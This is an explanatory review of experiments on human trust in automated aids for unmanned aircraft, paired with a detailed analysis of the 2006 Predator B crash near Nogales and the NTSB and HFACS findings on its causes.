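Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, varied the level of autonomy in a simulated search for soldiers along several possible convoy routes. Each participant watched the camera pictures from four aircraft, which flew themselves and photographed anything that looked like a target. Every photograph then had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the participant had to choose the route free of enemies. Participants completed one five-minute mission at each of the four levels of autonomy, in an order that varied from person to person.

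In the manual condition, participants labelled every photograph without help. In the advice condition, the software suggested a label, but participants still had to select one. In the consent condition, the software had already selected a label, which participants confirmed or changed. In the veto condition, the software entered a label itself, and participants could correct it only afterwards, so the name is slightly misleading. Rebensky and colleagues place this condition at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then informs the person.

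The experimenters designed the software to miss two of 26 targets in each mission and, when it supplied labels, to mislabel two of the other 24. They told participants to expect it to be right about 90% of the time. The analysis covers 41 people with an average age of 24, more than half of whom had never operated an unmanned aircraft.

| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Distress score | Workload score | People who chose a wrong route |
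|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 10.1 | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 10.6 | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 7.4 | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 8.0 | 52.6 | 2 |

Participants did better under consent and veto than under manual control and advice, with less stress and a lower workload. Consent and veto did not differ reliably, and neither did manual control and advice. Advice was little help, even though the software supplied the same labels as it did under consent. Hearing the label did not save participants time the way having it already filled in did. A photograph arrived about every 12 seconds on average, and participants complained that under advice they still had to examine and categorise each one.

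If the veto score counts all 26 targets, participants did only slightly better than the software would have done alone. A participant who changed nothing would have been right on 22 targets, or 85%. The average was 88.5%, so participants improved on the software by about one target per mission, when there were four mistakes to find. Under veto, they left the largest share of wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets that the software had missed. Rebensky and colleagues interpret this as a sign of complacency and prefer consent, which reduced workload while participants kept checking.

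They also cite the route choices as support for the middle levels, but four wrong routes against none is weak evidence. If the conditions were equal, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight.

Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each mission, and these ratings did not differ reliably between the levels. The experimenters also counted how often participants took photographs by hand, treating this as a sign of distrust. Participants did this most under advice. The difference in photograph counts between levels was statistically significant when tested alone, but the combined test of both trust measures narrowly missed significance.

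The photographs are hard to interpret as a measure of distrust. The software missed two targets in every mission, so a participant who photographed them was supervising well, and one who took no photographs may have been too busy. The wording also differed between conditions. The software reported what an aircraft "thinks" a target is under advice and what it had "marked" under consent, and "marked" may have sounded more certain. Rebensky and colleagues also removed six people whose trust ratings or photograph counts lay at least two standard deviations from the average. This is a common way to handle outliers, but in a study of trust it removes the people most likely to rely on a machine far too much or far too little.

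### When it pays to accept the machine's answer

A person may accept most of a machine's answers because they judged them well or because they didn't check them, so researchers need a way to tell which. Suppose an aid labels 100 targets and gets 90 right, while the person would get 80% right working alone. For each target, the person either accepts the aid's label or rejects it and judges the target alone. Suppose also that they still get 80% of the rejected targets right, whatever their reason for rejecting the label.

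Accepting everything gives 90 right answers. Rejecting one of the aid's errors turns a certain wrong answer into one that is right 80% of the time, a gain of 0.8. Rejecting one of its good calls turns a certain right answer into one that is right 80% of the time, a loss of 0.2. The total is therefore:

right answers = 90 + 0.8 × (errors caught) − 0.2 × (good calls rejected)

| What the person does | Errors caught, of 10 | Good calls rejected, of 90 | Right answers, of 100 |
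|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Catches half the errors and rejects 5% of the good calls | 5 | 4.5 | 93.1 |
| Catches most errors but rejects half the good calls | 8 | 45 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 9.5 calls at random | 0.95 | 8.55 | 89.1 |
| Ignores the aid | 10 | 90 | 80 |

The person who catches eight errors ends up with fewer right answers than someone who never checks, because one catch offsets only four needless rejections and this person makes more than five for each catch. In the second and fourth rows, both people accept 90.5 calls out of 100, but one gets about 93 right and the other 89, because the first rejects more of the aid's errors. An experiment that reports how often people accepted the aid's advice, without separating good advice from bad, would show the same result for both.

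The assumption about the rejected calls matters a great deal, and it suits a person who sets the aid's answer aside and looks at the target afresh. Someone who rejects a label because they are already convinced of another will be wrong every time the aid was right. If both people behaved this way but were right about every error they caught, the selective person would score 90.5 and the wary one 53. Accuracy could also fall because the targets that fool the aid, such as a vehicle half hidden by smoke, are often hard for people too.

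An operator who ignores an aid that is right on only 70 of 100 calls gets 80 right, while one who accepts every call gets 70. An operator who catches half the aid's errors and rejects 5% of its good calls gets about 81, which hardly justifies consulting it. Operators therefore have good reason to treat a 90% aid and a 70% aid very differently.

### Reliable and unreliable aids

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested those two levels of reliability with trained US Army operators of the Shadow and Gray Eagle. They wanted a dependable way to raise and lower trust in later research. Earlier reviews had found that a machine's performance was one of the strongest influences on trust in it, and similar experiments had produced differences in trust of about one standard deviation.

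Twenty-two operators each flew a 60-minute mission in the Army's simulator after a working day of more than twelve hours. Their main task was to search a crowded area for an important target. They also tested a new identification system that alerted them to enemy armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny each alert. For half of the operators, 90% of the alerts were genuine, and for the other half, 70% were.

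The two trust questionnaires that the operators filled in afterwards showed no difference between the groups. Wilson and colleagues put the effect at less than 0.2 standard deviations, a fifth of what they had expected. The pandemic had kept them from recruiting the planned 34 people. With 11 in each group, they had only about a 60% chance of detecting even the large effect they had expected, so the result does not show that reliability is unimportant.

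The operators with the better system rated it as more consistent, so they seem to have noticed something. They also agreed more strongly that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain. That answer is harder to interpret, because the full questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, and a few single questions out of many will differ by chance. The mission may have given operators too little evidence to judge the system. Each used only one version, and only as a secondary task. If it had issued ten alerts, for example, operators with the better system would have seen one false alarm and the others three, which is a small difference to base an opinion on.

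Wilson and colleagues then sorted operators into low, medium and high fatigue by their answers to three questions after the mission, and compared trust in the two systems within each level. Operators trusted the more reliable system more at every level, by 0.41 points among the least tired, 1.38 in the middle group and 5.02 among the most tired. Tired operators seem to have distinguished more sharply between the two systems, which agrees with two earlier studies that the paper cites. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people resent the effort of monitoring an unreliable aid and go back to their own judgement.

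The finding is only a lead for further research. The experiment split 22 people into six groups, with fewer than four in each on average, so one or two unusual operators could produce the whole pattern. The experimenters also measured fatigue after the mission, when an hour of false alarms may itself have tired the operators. They recorded how often operators clicked on the system's suggestions, which would have shown whether reliance changed, but did not report the results.

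In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) measured trust during the task instead of after it. Their 28 participants, only five of whom had worked as pilots or sensor operators for unmanned aircraft, directed drones over a simulated Houston after a tornado. They had to find 20 survivors and deliver water, food or medical supplies. Each person completed four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight.

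The software proposed flight paths throughout, alternating between good and poor proposals every three minutes. A good proposal gave a clear path from a drone carrying supplies to a survivor who needed them. A poor one might cross a smoke-filled no-fly zone or leave the search area. Nobody told the participants that the quality would change. They could read a proposal before accepting or rejecting it, or respond without reading. If they responded without reading, "reject" dismissed the whole list and "accept" made the software choose a proposal at random. Regular prompts appeared for them to rate their trust from 1 to 5 by pressing a key, and they could change the rating at any time.

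Ratings and behaviour were somewhat related, with people more likely to accept proposals unread when their latest rating was high. But of 841 sets of proposals, participants dismissed 96 unread and accepted a path unread from only 23, so the evidence about blind acceptance comes from very few decisions. The statistical test also treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent, so a few habitually trusting or suspicious participants could make the link look more certain than it is.

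Participants read 81% of the sets of proposals, and those who read them judged them fairly well, accepting good proposals nearly three times as often as poor ones. Even so, 13 of the 28 participants did not report noticing any change in quality. First impressions seem to have lasted, as people rejected more of the later good proposals in missions that began with poor ones. During the first three minutes, average trust was 2.98 with good proposals and 2.66 with poor ones, a small difference given that a poor route might lead through smoke.

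Trust ratings had no meaningful relationship with participants' performance. Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was light enough for participants to check almost everything, which would have left little room for trust to affect performance. A software fault may also have mattered. Each proposed path started from the drone's position when the software generated it, so a drone that had since moved had to fly back first. Participants might therefore have sensibly rejected paths that were good when generated but had since become outdated.

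### Flying with a synthetic pilot

A group at Arizona State University has studied teams in which the machine takes a crew member's place, rather than helping one person who remains in charge. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) summarise three of the group's experiments in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*. A three-member team photographs targets from a simulated aircraft and communicates only by text message. The navigator tells the pilot where to fly and under what restrictions. The pilot and the photographer then agree on a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. A team that makes these exchanges in the wrong order or too late will fly past its target.

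The synthetic member of the team was the pilot. In one experiment, a human participant played this role. In another, the pilot was a working computer model of human thinking with a limited ability to converse. In the third, a trained experimenter imitated such a model while the team dealt with failures of the automation, failures of the synthetic pilot and simulated cyber-attacks. This is called a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the machine. The method lets researchers study a machine that nobody can yet build, but the results depend on how well the person imitates it.

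Demir and colleagues analysed the timing of the messages as well as the photographs. Their main measure, called determinism, shows how far a team repeats its own sequences of communication. They plot each moment at which an earlier pattern recurs, and a repeated sequence appears as a diagonal line of points. Determinism is the share of all the recurrent points that fall on lines of at least a minimum length:

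determinism = Σ l·P(l) for l ≥ minimum length ÷ Σ l·P(l) for all l

Here l is the length of a line and P(l) is how common lines of that length are. If 70 of 100 recurrent points lie on long enough lines, determinism is 70%. Scores range from zero for a team that never repeats itself to 100% for one that repeats itself perfectly.

Teams with a synthetic pilot coordinated rigidly because the pilot communicated passively. All-human teams were less stable. The best-performing teams, which included an experimenter, fell in between. In the third experiment, this moderate flexibility also helped teams overcome failures. The synthetic pilot's communication style gradually spread to its teammates, so a crew member who seldom volunteers information can make the whole team worse at sharing it. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on the aviation research, attributes the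 lower situation awareness of mixed teams to synthetic members' failure to anticipate what others need, particularly when something unexpected happens.

In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) used the same simulated task and found that trust in the synthetic pilot fell over time in teams at every performance level. It was lowest in the teams that performed worst. Low trust could have made those teams coordinate badly, or poor performance could have lowered their trust. The second explanation has some support, because members of the low- and medium-performing teams also reported lower trust in their human colleagues. A decline in trust is not necessarily harmful, since people who begin with high expectations and then discover a machine's limits ought to trust it less.

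Some of the difficulty may come from the word "synthetic". Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, told some participants that their third crew member was a person elsewhere and others that it was a synthetic agent, although it was a person in both cases. In their preliminary observations, teams that believed the crew member was synthetic ignored it more and sent it terser messages. A capable machine treated this way might receive too little information to do its job well, which would give its teammates reason to trust it less.

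Stated trust can also differ between teams with similar results. In the search-and-rescue experiment in *When robots reshape teams*, mission commanders trusted the navigator less in teams that included a robot than in all-human teams. The two kinds of team found an average of 4.2 and 4.7 victims, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Trust over three years of flight tests

Lee and See's definition of trust requires that a person have something to lose, and in a simulator no aircraft is at risk. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined trust in real flights. They used a small two-seat aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot on board. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted it with a system that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. Two test pilots and three engineers took part in tests between 2021 and 2023 that produced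 about 200 hours of data.

Wang and colleagues describe each flight with two curves on a scale from 0 to 1, one for the crew member's trust in the system and one for the threshold, which is how much trust the situation requires. The crew member takes over when the threshold rises above their trust. On this account, they can intervene without having lost any trust in the system, because the task has become riskier or because they want something different from it.

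The threshold was low during taxiing, though pilots sometimes took over because the system accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. It rose during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the disconnect switch, and fell again once the aircraft was high enough to recover from an engine failure. In cruise, trust grew slowly as the system held its course more precisely than the pilot did. The threshold was highest during landing. Pilots also tolerated more violent test manoeuvres when they flew them by hand, although they knew the system had finer control.

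These observations are plausible, and the point about taxiing helps to explain why a takeover is poor evidence of distrust. The curves are much weaker evidence. Nobody recorded trust during the flights. The same pilots and engineers estimated it afterwards from cockpit videos and flight data, relying partly on body language and how often the pilot had disconnected the system. The curves can't explain those actions, since the crew used the actions to draw them. Because neither curve was measured, one can also explain any takeover afterwards by lowering one curve or raising the other.

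The two hundred hours of flying provide a lot of data about the aircraft, but they all involve the same five people. Their agreement may reflect a shared culture or knowledge of each other's views, and two pilots are too few to separate the effect of experience from that of temperament. Test pilots also differ from routine supervisors because their job is to expect trouble. A supervisor who has watched a thousand uneventful deliveries may not stay ready to intervene. The paper covers normal operations, so it offers little evidence on how trust recovers after a serious failure. Five of its seven authors work for Ribbit, and the company withheld some details as proprietary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstructed the trust levels and call for controlled tests with repeatable manoeuvres. Their study can suggest what those tests should look for, such as a threshold that rises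 before landing, but it can't establish how common the pattern is.

*Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces* (Navickienė, 2026) reports interviews, rather than experiments, with six people who had flown drones for the Lithuanian armed forces. They linked their trust to the weather, a stable video signal, the control range and knowing that the drone had a safe procedure for a lost link. They said it fell most in unexpected and critical situations. Some also lost trust when equipment did not perform as its manufacturer had claimed. Six interviews prove little about operators in general, but their accounts are consistent with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that trust depends heavily on the situation, and a single rating for a whole aircraft would miss most of that variation.

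### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Timing explains part of the disagreement. Most questionnaires come after a mission, when people remember the last few minutes or one dramatic mistake better than the rest. In a thesis on measuring trust, Bhatti (2021) criticizes the usual scales for capturing it after the fact or at one particular moment. In Hartzler and colleagues' missions, the quality of the advice changed every three minutes. A rating at the end would have averaged over two good periods and two bad ones, and might have been the same for a participant who adjusted well to each change and one who noticed nothing.

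Asking for trust ratings during the task addresses the timing problem but disrupts the work. Participants in the tornado missions often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them aloud. Each rating also stands until the participant changes it, so the rating recorded with a decision may reflect how they felt a minute earlier.

Questionnaires and behavioural tests also measure different things. Hartzler and colleagues note that most questionnaires cover beliefs about how trustworthy a machine is, whereas behaviour also depends on risk, workload and confidence in one's own ability. If checking the machine is quick, even a trusting person will do it, and trust will seem to have no effect on behaviour.

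Behaviour can also be hard to interpret because experimenters must decide in advance what each action means. Rebensky and colleagues counted taking photographs by hand as distrust, though it could equally be diligence. Hartzler and colleagues classed reading a proposal before deciding as a sign of moderately low trust, though it could be routine, like reading a checklist before a flight.

Questionnaire scores are also hard to compare when each person uses only one system, as in the Army study. An operator whose system is right 70% of the time may give it four out of five because it is better than what they are used to, while an operator whose system is right 90% of the time may give it the same score because they expected better. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that existing surveys, developed for trust between people or in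 simple automation, may miss what matters in teams of people and autonomous systems.

The most informative measure of calibration would record each decision and whether the machine was right, as in the 100-call example. Counting the errors operators catch and the good calls they reject shows whether they rely on the machine appropriately, which a trust score alone cannot show. The trust score can still help explain their behaviour. An operator who misses errors while reporting low trust may be overloaded or short of information, and trying to make them more sceptical would not help.

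### Does it help to show the machine's reasons?

If people misjudge a machine because they can't see how it reached its answer, designers could show them. An explanation improves calibration only if it makes people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. If it makes them accept more of both, it only raises reliance. In the 100-call example, if both people accepted every answer, the wary one would rise from 87 right answers to 90 and the selective one would fall from 93 to 90.

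Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied explanations on a display for supervising four search drones. A drone that detected mist, for example, might fly lower and slower, and the display would show what it had detected and how it was responding. A detailed version added a box with the reasons, the changes in speed and height, and camera frames as evidence. In some scenes the drone was wrong, such as when it mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it.

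The researchers analysed answers from 78 online workers without drone experience, who each watched one recorded mission of about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. When two events happened at once, 64% of the online workers understood both drones' actions with the brief explanation, compared with 48% with the detailed one. Participants complained that too much was happening too fast. The finding makes sense, but only about 16 online workers watched each video, so the difference amounts to two or three people, which is too few to settle how much detail a display should have.

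The results were more worrying when the drone made mistakes, because the display told people what it was doing without enabling them to judge whether it was right. When the drone wrongly reported a person, nearly nine in ten online workers understood what it was doing. Yet they answered only 23% of questions about what was really happening correctly, compared with 62.5% in a scene where the drone was right. Five of the seven experts also accepted the false detection, even though the video was on the screen.

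Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't show this because nobody watched the same scenes without explanations. The false detection may have been hard to spot, as many viewers complained that they had difficulty recognising objects in that video. The scene in which the drone was correct was also about mist, so viewers had something different to check. Because they watched recordings and could not intervene, the study measures understanding and belief rather than reliance.

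It is unclear whether explanations raise trust. Rebensky and colleagues cite a study of self-driving cars by Du and colleagues, who found no evidence that further explanations led to higher ratings. But Navickienė cites research from 2026 suggesting that visual, sound and touch feedback can support trust in drones that share control with a person. Neither result would show whether trust is well calibrated, since more trust is an improvement only where people trusted the machine too little.

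In that case, evidence about a machine's record may work better than its reasons. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people at first trusted an unfamiliar aid but, after working with it, used it too little even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own ended this under-use. In the 100-call example, the wary person would learn from such feedback that the aid gets 90 calls right and they get 80, which is a good reason to reject fewer of its calls, but they would not learn which ten to reject.

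To help operators calibrate their trust, the display has to give them something they can check. A message that a drone has detected a person and is following them fully explains the drone's behaviour, but it gives the operator no way to discover a mistake. A camera frame can reveal one, if the operator has time to look and can make out what is in it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore recommend short explanations that let people validate the information, with priority for events that could endanger the mission. An experiment to test whether such a display improves calibration would need four conditions, with the explanation present or absent and the machine right or wrong. The explanation would have to increase acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones.

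## The Predator B crash at Nogales, 2006: a transfer of control and a finding of pilot error

On 25 April 2006, a pilot at a control station in Arizona unknowingly shut off the fuel to a Predator B, and his screens gave him little help in noticing the mistake. The aircraft had a 66-foot wingspan and weighed up to 10,000 pounds. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned it and used it to watch the Mexican border, while its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract. The aircraft glided for about a quarter of an hour and hit a hillside near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, but hurt nobody. According to *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007), this was the first unmanned aircraft crash that the NTSB investigated.

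### One lever with two functions

The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes two nearly identical consoles in the control station at Libby Army Airfield. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Either console could do either job, so some controls, including the condition lever, had different functions depending on whether the console was used to fly the aircraft or work the camera.

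| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. A pilot who switched control to the second console without first pushing its lever forward would therefore stop the engine. The checklist required matching the levers before switching and having a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back. CBP's own procedure was for the avionics technician to act as co-pilot during the switch.

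Crews had reason to know this checklist well, because the consoles often froze. A log in the control station listed 16 lockups since mid-December 2005. On the evening of the flight, the first console twice failed to connect with the aircraft. A technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, which seemed to fix the problem, and the aircraft took off almost two hours late. Werfelman reports that the technician did this because there were very few spare parts. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, such a swap may simply move the fault to the backup console.

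The pilot had 3,571 flying hours, including 519 on the Predator A, a smaller and simpler aircraft, but only 27 on the Predator B, five of them in training. The Predator A has no condition lever to match between consoles, so flying it had not taught him to make that check. No Predator B simulator was available, and he had missed five parts of the conversion course, including handovers on the ground and in the air.

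An Air Force representative was supposed to review the pilot's training before CBP approved him. General Atomics asked CBP to add him to its list of pilots before that review was complete. A CBP employee who was still training for the equivalent job agreed verbally, on condition that an instructor was physically present in the control station. On the night of the crash, the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp. Ten days later, the Air Force representative turned the pilot down because of the missing training.

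### From the frozen screen to the hillside

The pilot began his second shift at 03:00. Soon afterwards a screen on the first console went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the agent he needed the other seat, and the agent left the control station. The pilot checked that the ignition and the stability system were on, but did not use the checklist or match the levers. He later told investigators he had been in a hurry. At some point he phoned the instructor. The technician, meanwhile, was moving between the consoles and his own workstation to record what had gone wrong.

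| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the "stop" position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data from the aircraft |
| About 03:40 | The pilot tells air traffic control that he has lost the link |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

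The warning appeared four seconds after the transfer but was easy to miss. It came up on a lower screen that could show several highlighted warnings at once, in no order of priority. The tone that came with it was the same for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought it meant they had lost the satellite link. The upper screen on the first console normally showed engine readings, which turned red when something was wrong. The upper screen on the second console usually didn't show these readings, because a camera operator has no use for them, and the pilot said it showed none that night. The pilot was also on the ground and couldn't hear the engine stop, as a pilot on board would have.

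The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The technician remembered him saying that the second console had locked up too. It had not, and the NTSB concluded from the recorded data that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly.

The crew believed that neither console worked, so they deliberately cut the radio link by switching off the ground transmitter. They wanted the aircraft to follow its lost-link plan while they sorted out the consoles. The pilot expected the plan to take it up to 15,000 feet and around a set course. The instructor arrived shortly afterwards, looked at the controls and said the controls were in the wrong positions. He tried to regain contact from the main station and from a mobile one nearby, but the aircraft had already sunk too low for a direct radio signal to reach it.

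They had very little time. Earlier that month, the FAA had raised the aircraft's operating height from 13,000 to 15,000 feet to keep it within radio range. If the aircraft started at 15,000 feet and descended steadily to the hillside, at about 3,800 feet, it lost roughly 660 feet a minute and passed 13,000 feet about three minutes after the engine stopped. The data ended after two minutes. The estimate is rough because the terrain and the rate of descent varied, but it suggests that an instructor across the ramp was too far away to help.

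### Why the automatic response failed

The aircraft began to follow its lost-link plan, but the plan could keep it in the air only if the engine was running, and there were two obstacles to the aircraft restarting the engine by itself.

The closed fuel valve was the more basic obstacle to a restart. The aircraft could restart its engine automatically only with the condition lever in its forward range, and the last command it had received was to close the valve. Its software could not open the valve without a command from the pilot.

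The other was electrical. Once the engine stopped, the aircraft ran on its battery and switched off some equipment to save power. Among the first equipment it switched off was its Iridium satellite link, a backup that allowed limited control through the autopilot. The automatic ignition, part of the system for recovering from an engine failure, worked only when that link was on, so it was disabled too. Keeping the link on would not have been enough to restart the engine, because the fuel valve would still have been closed. The satellite control function on the second console was also out of order that night.

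The plan contained a separate mistake. The pilot who prepared the mission had entered a lost-link height of 9,000 feet, which was suitable near the airfield, and nobody increased it when the aircraft moved on. An aircraft already above its lost-link height skips the initial climb and heads for a point at that height. Even with a working engine, the Predator B would therefore have descended out of the band between 14,000 and 16,000 feet that the FAA had reserved for it.

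The battery-saving routine also turned off the transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control. According to a second letter, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA, controllers expected the aircraft to fly back to its base because it had done so after earlier lost links. CBP had changed the plan without telling them. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency, and for nearly three hours the controllers did not know where the aircraft was. The manager of the control centre later said he had not considered the crash an aircraft accident because nobody had boarded the aircraft. The NTSB's own rules defined an accident in terms of people boarding and leaving.

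### What the NTSB blamed and what it wanted changed

The NTSB's reports end with a formal statement of probable cause, sometimes followed by a list of contributing factors. At Nogales, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist when he switched consoles, with the result that the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped, and the absence of the instructor CBP had required. The contributing factors were the repeated, unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures, and inadequate oversight of the programme by "the operator", meaning CBP.

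"Pilot error" is therefore an incomplete summary of the finding. But the formal statement also leaves out an important cause, the console design that made the mistake so easy. It mentions neither the lever's double function nor the poor warnings.

The 22 recommendations have a different emphasis. Of the 17 addressed to CBP, only three directly concern the training or number of pilots. They call for practice in emergency procedures, training in what the aircraft does after a lost link, and a backup pilot or equivalent. Five ask for changes to the design:

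- protection against accidental engine shutdown
- clearer warnings, in order of urgency
- a transponder that keeps working when the engine stops
- enough emergency power for essential systems
- a way to restart the engine without a direct radio link

Another five concern maintenance, including finding the cause of the lockups, stocking spare parts and having qualified engineers oversee the contractor. The remaining four are for safer lost-link routes, regular meetings with air traffic controllers, recordings of crew conversations and an overall safety plan. The five recommendations to the FAA partly repeat these, but also include applying the emergency procedures for piloted aircraft to unmanned ones and requiring every operating organisation to report safety-related malfunctions within 30 days.

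The NTSB's chairman, Mark Rosenker, emphasised training. "The pilot is still the pilot," he said, whether at a remote console or on a flight deck. This is a reasonable argument for high standards of training, but a well-trained pilot could still make the same mistake at the same console. The most direct remedy would be to block a transfer of control while the levers are in different positions. Such a change was proposed after the crash, but the NTSB could not assess it because CBP and General Atomics had not yet released the details.

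Concannon and Worrells, in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*, asked crew members in 2012 how far these recommendations had taken effect. Of the 39 who answered, 34 agreed that their aircraft had protection against accidental engine shutdown. Fewer agreed that the warnings were adequate (28 for the visual warnings and 24 for the audible ones). The answers are weak evidence that the problems had gone away, because crew members volunteered for the survey and Concannon worked for General Atomics. They suggest, however, that the warnings had improved less than the shutdown protection.

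### The four tiers of HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, is another way to organise the causes of an accident. It builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each level of an organisation is a slice with holes in it and an accident happens when the holes line up. Analysts start with the acts closest to the accident and work back through the conditions that made them likely, the people who supervised the work, and the organisations that set the rules and budgets.

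Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied it to the Nogales crash in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, working from the NTSB's findings. The table compares their classification with the NTSB's treatment of the same causes.

| Tier | Causes that Carrigan and colleagues list | The NTSB's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The pilot skipped the checklist and switched with the second seat empty; the technician did not act as co-pilot; the agent left | Failure to use the checklist is part of the probable cause |
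| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The lever's design; the restart system's dependence on the satellite link; the lockups; the outdated lost-link height | The lockups are a contributing factor; the others led to recommendations |
| Unsafe supervision | CBP did not make sure that the instructor was present; the instructor did not supervise | The instructor's absence is part of the probable cause |
| Organisational influences | Lax oversight of maintenance and training at CBP; no simulator; lax certification of pilots and too little reliability analysis at General Atomics; confusion over who could approve pilots | Maintenance and CBP's oversight are contributing factors; the brief and the letter to CBP cover most of the rest |

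Under this classification, the lever is one of the causes of the crash rather than part of the background. Carrigan and colleagues treat the pilot's mistake as mode confusion, in which a person does not realise that a machine is in a different state and so misjudges how it will respond. The lever was set correctly for the camera, but when control was transferred it began to control the engine, for which that setting was wrong. On this account, the designers created the conditions for the error, and better training could only make it less likely.

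Failures of maintenance and supervision also contributed to the crash. The pilot switched consoles because the first had locked up, a fault that had occurred many times before and had not been fixed. He was alone at the controls because nobody enforced the condition of his approval that an instructor be present. If General Atomics had fixed the lockups or CBP had insisted on the instructor's presence, he might not have had to carry out an unfamiliar procedure alone in the middle of the night.

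### How much the reanalysis adds

In its letter to CBP, the NTSB criticised the agency for not requiring General Atomics to carry out a comprehensive safety assessment of the aircraft, and found that both organisations had come to accept the lockups as routine. It had therefore already identified the lack of reliability analysis and the culture of complacency, which Carrigan and colleagues single out when they claim that HFACS uncovered organisational causes the NTSB had missed. The HFACS analysis did give these problems more prominence.

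*The Hidden Human Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Johnson and Shea, 2008) reanalyzes the crash by a different method and supports this reading. Its charts link each event to the conditions behind it and cite a page of the NTSB's letter for most boxes. The paper finds many of the same causes, including poor maintenance records, missing risk assessment and a habit of working around faults. Both reanalyses relied on the NTSB's investigation, so some agreement was to be expected, and most of the credit belongs to the investigators who collected the facts.

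Because the flight counted as a government operation, CBP was responsible for its own safety oversight in many areas where the FAA would oversee a private company. Johnson and Shea suggest that an independent regulator might have dealt with the lockups sooner, a point the HFACS tiers don't bring out. This is plausible, though the crash alone can't prove it.

Carrigan and colleagues also suggested that the software adjust the lost-link height automatically as the aircraft moves away from the airfield, which would remove a task that pilots can easily forget. They proposed a lockout when the levers disagree, which resembles the change that the NTSB's letter had already mentioned.

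Their classification makes the crash look overwhelmingly organisational because only four of its 16 causes are unsafe acts, but those numbers depend on how finely one divides the causes. Three of the four unsafe acts describe the same problem, that nobody qualified was in the second seat. It also seems harsh to blame the Border Patrol agent for leaving, since the pilot had asked for his seat and the checklist called for a second pilot, not a camera operator.

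In one place, Carrigan and colleagues also say that the instructor reached the control station after the crash. According to the NTSB, he came in shortly after the technician switched off the transmitter, and the aircraft was still in the air when he tried to regain contact. The timing matters because they use his quick diagnosis as evidence that he could have prevented the accident. He probably could have if he had been there from the start. He would have had a chance to stop the pilot from switching with mismatched levers, and then about two minutes to push the lever forward and restart the engine.

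HFACS cannot show whether following the checklist would have saved the aircraft, because it sorts causes without estimating what would have happened if one of them had been absent. The recorded lever position is good evidence that matching the controls would have kept the fuel valve open, so following the checklist would very probably have prevented this engine failure. It would not have guaranteed a safe flight, because the first console would still have frozen and the second now contained a processor card from it. If the second had frozen as well, the crew would have had to rely on a lost-link plan with the wrong height in it.

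It is even less certain that more training would have made the pilot use the checklist. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that a fully trained pilot might not have made the same errors. The parts of the course he had not completed included handovers, but the NTSB found no specific training in switching between consoles in his records. He might have finished the course and still never have practised the procedure that went wrong.

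### Other failed transfers

Almost the same failure had occurred in July 2004 on the Altair, a closely related aircraft also made by General Atomics. A fuel switch in the wrong position apparently stopped the engine after a change of consoles, but the pilot restarted it. General Atomics therefore had an example of the hazard nearly two years before the Predator B crashed.

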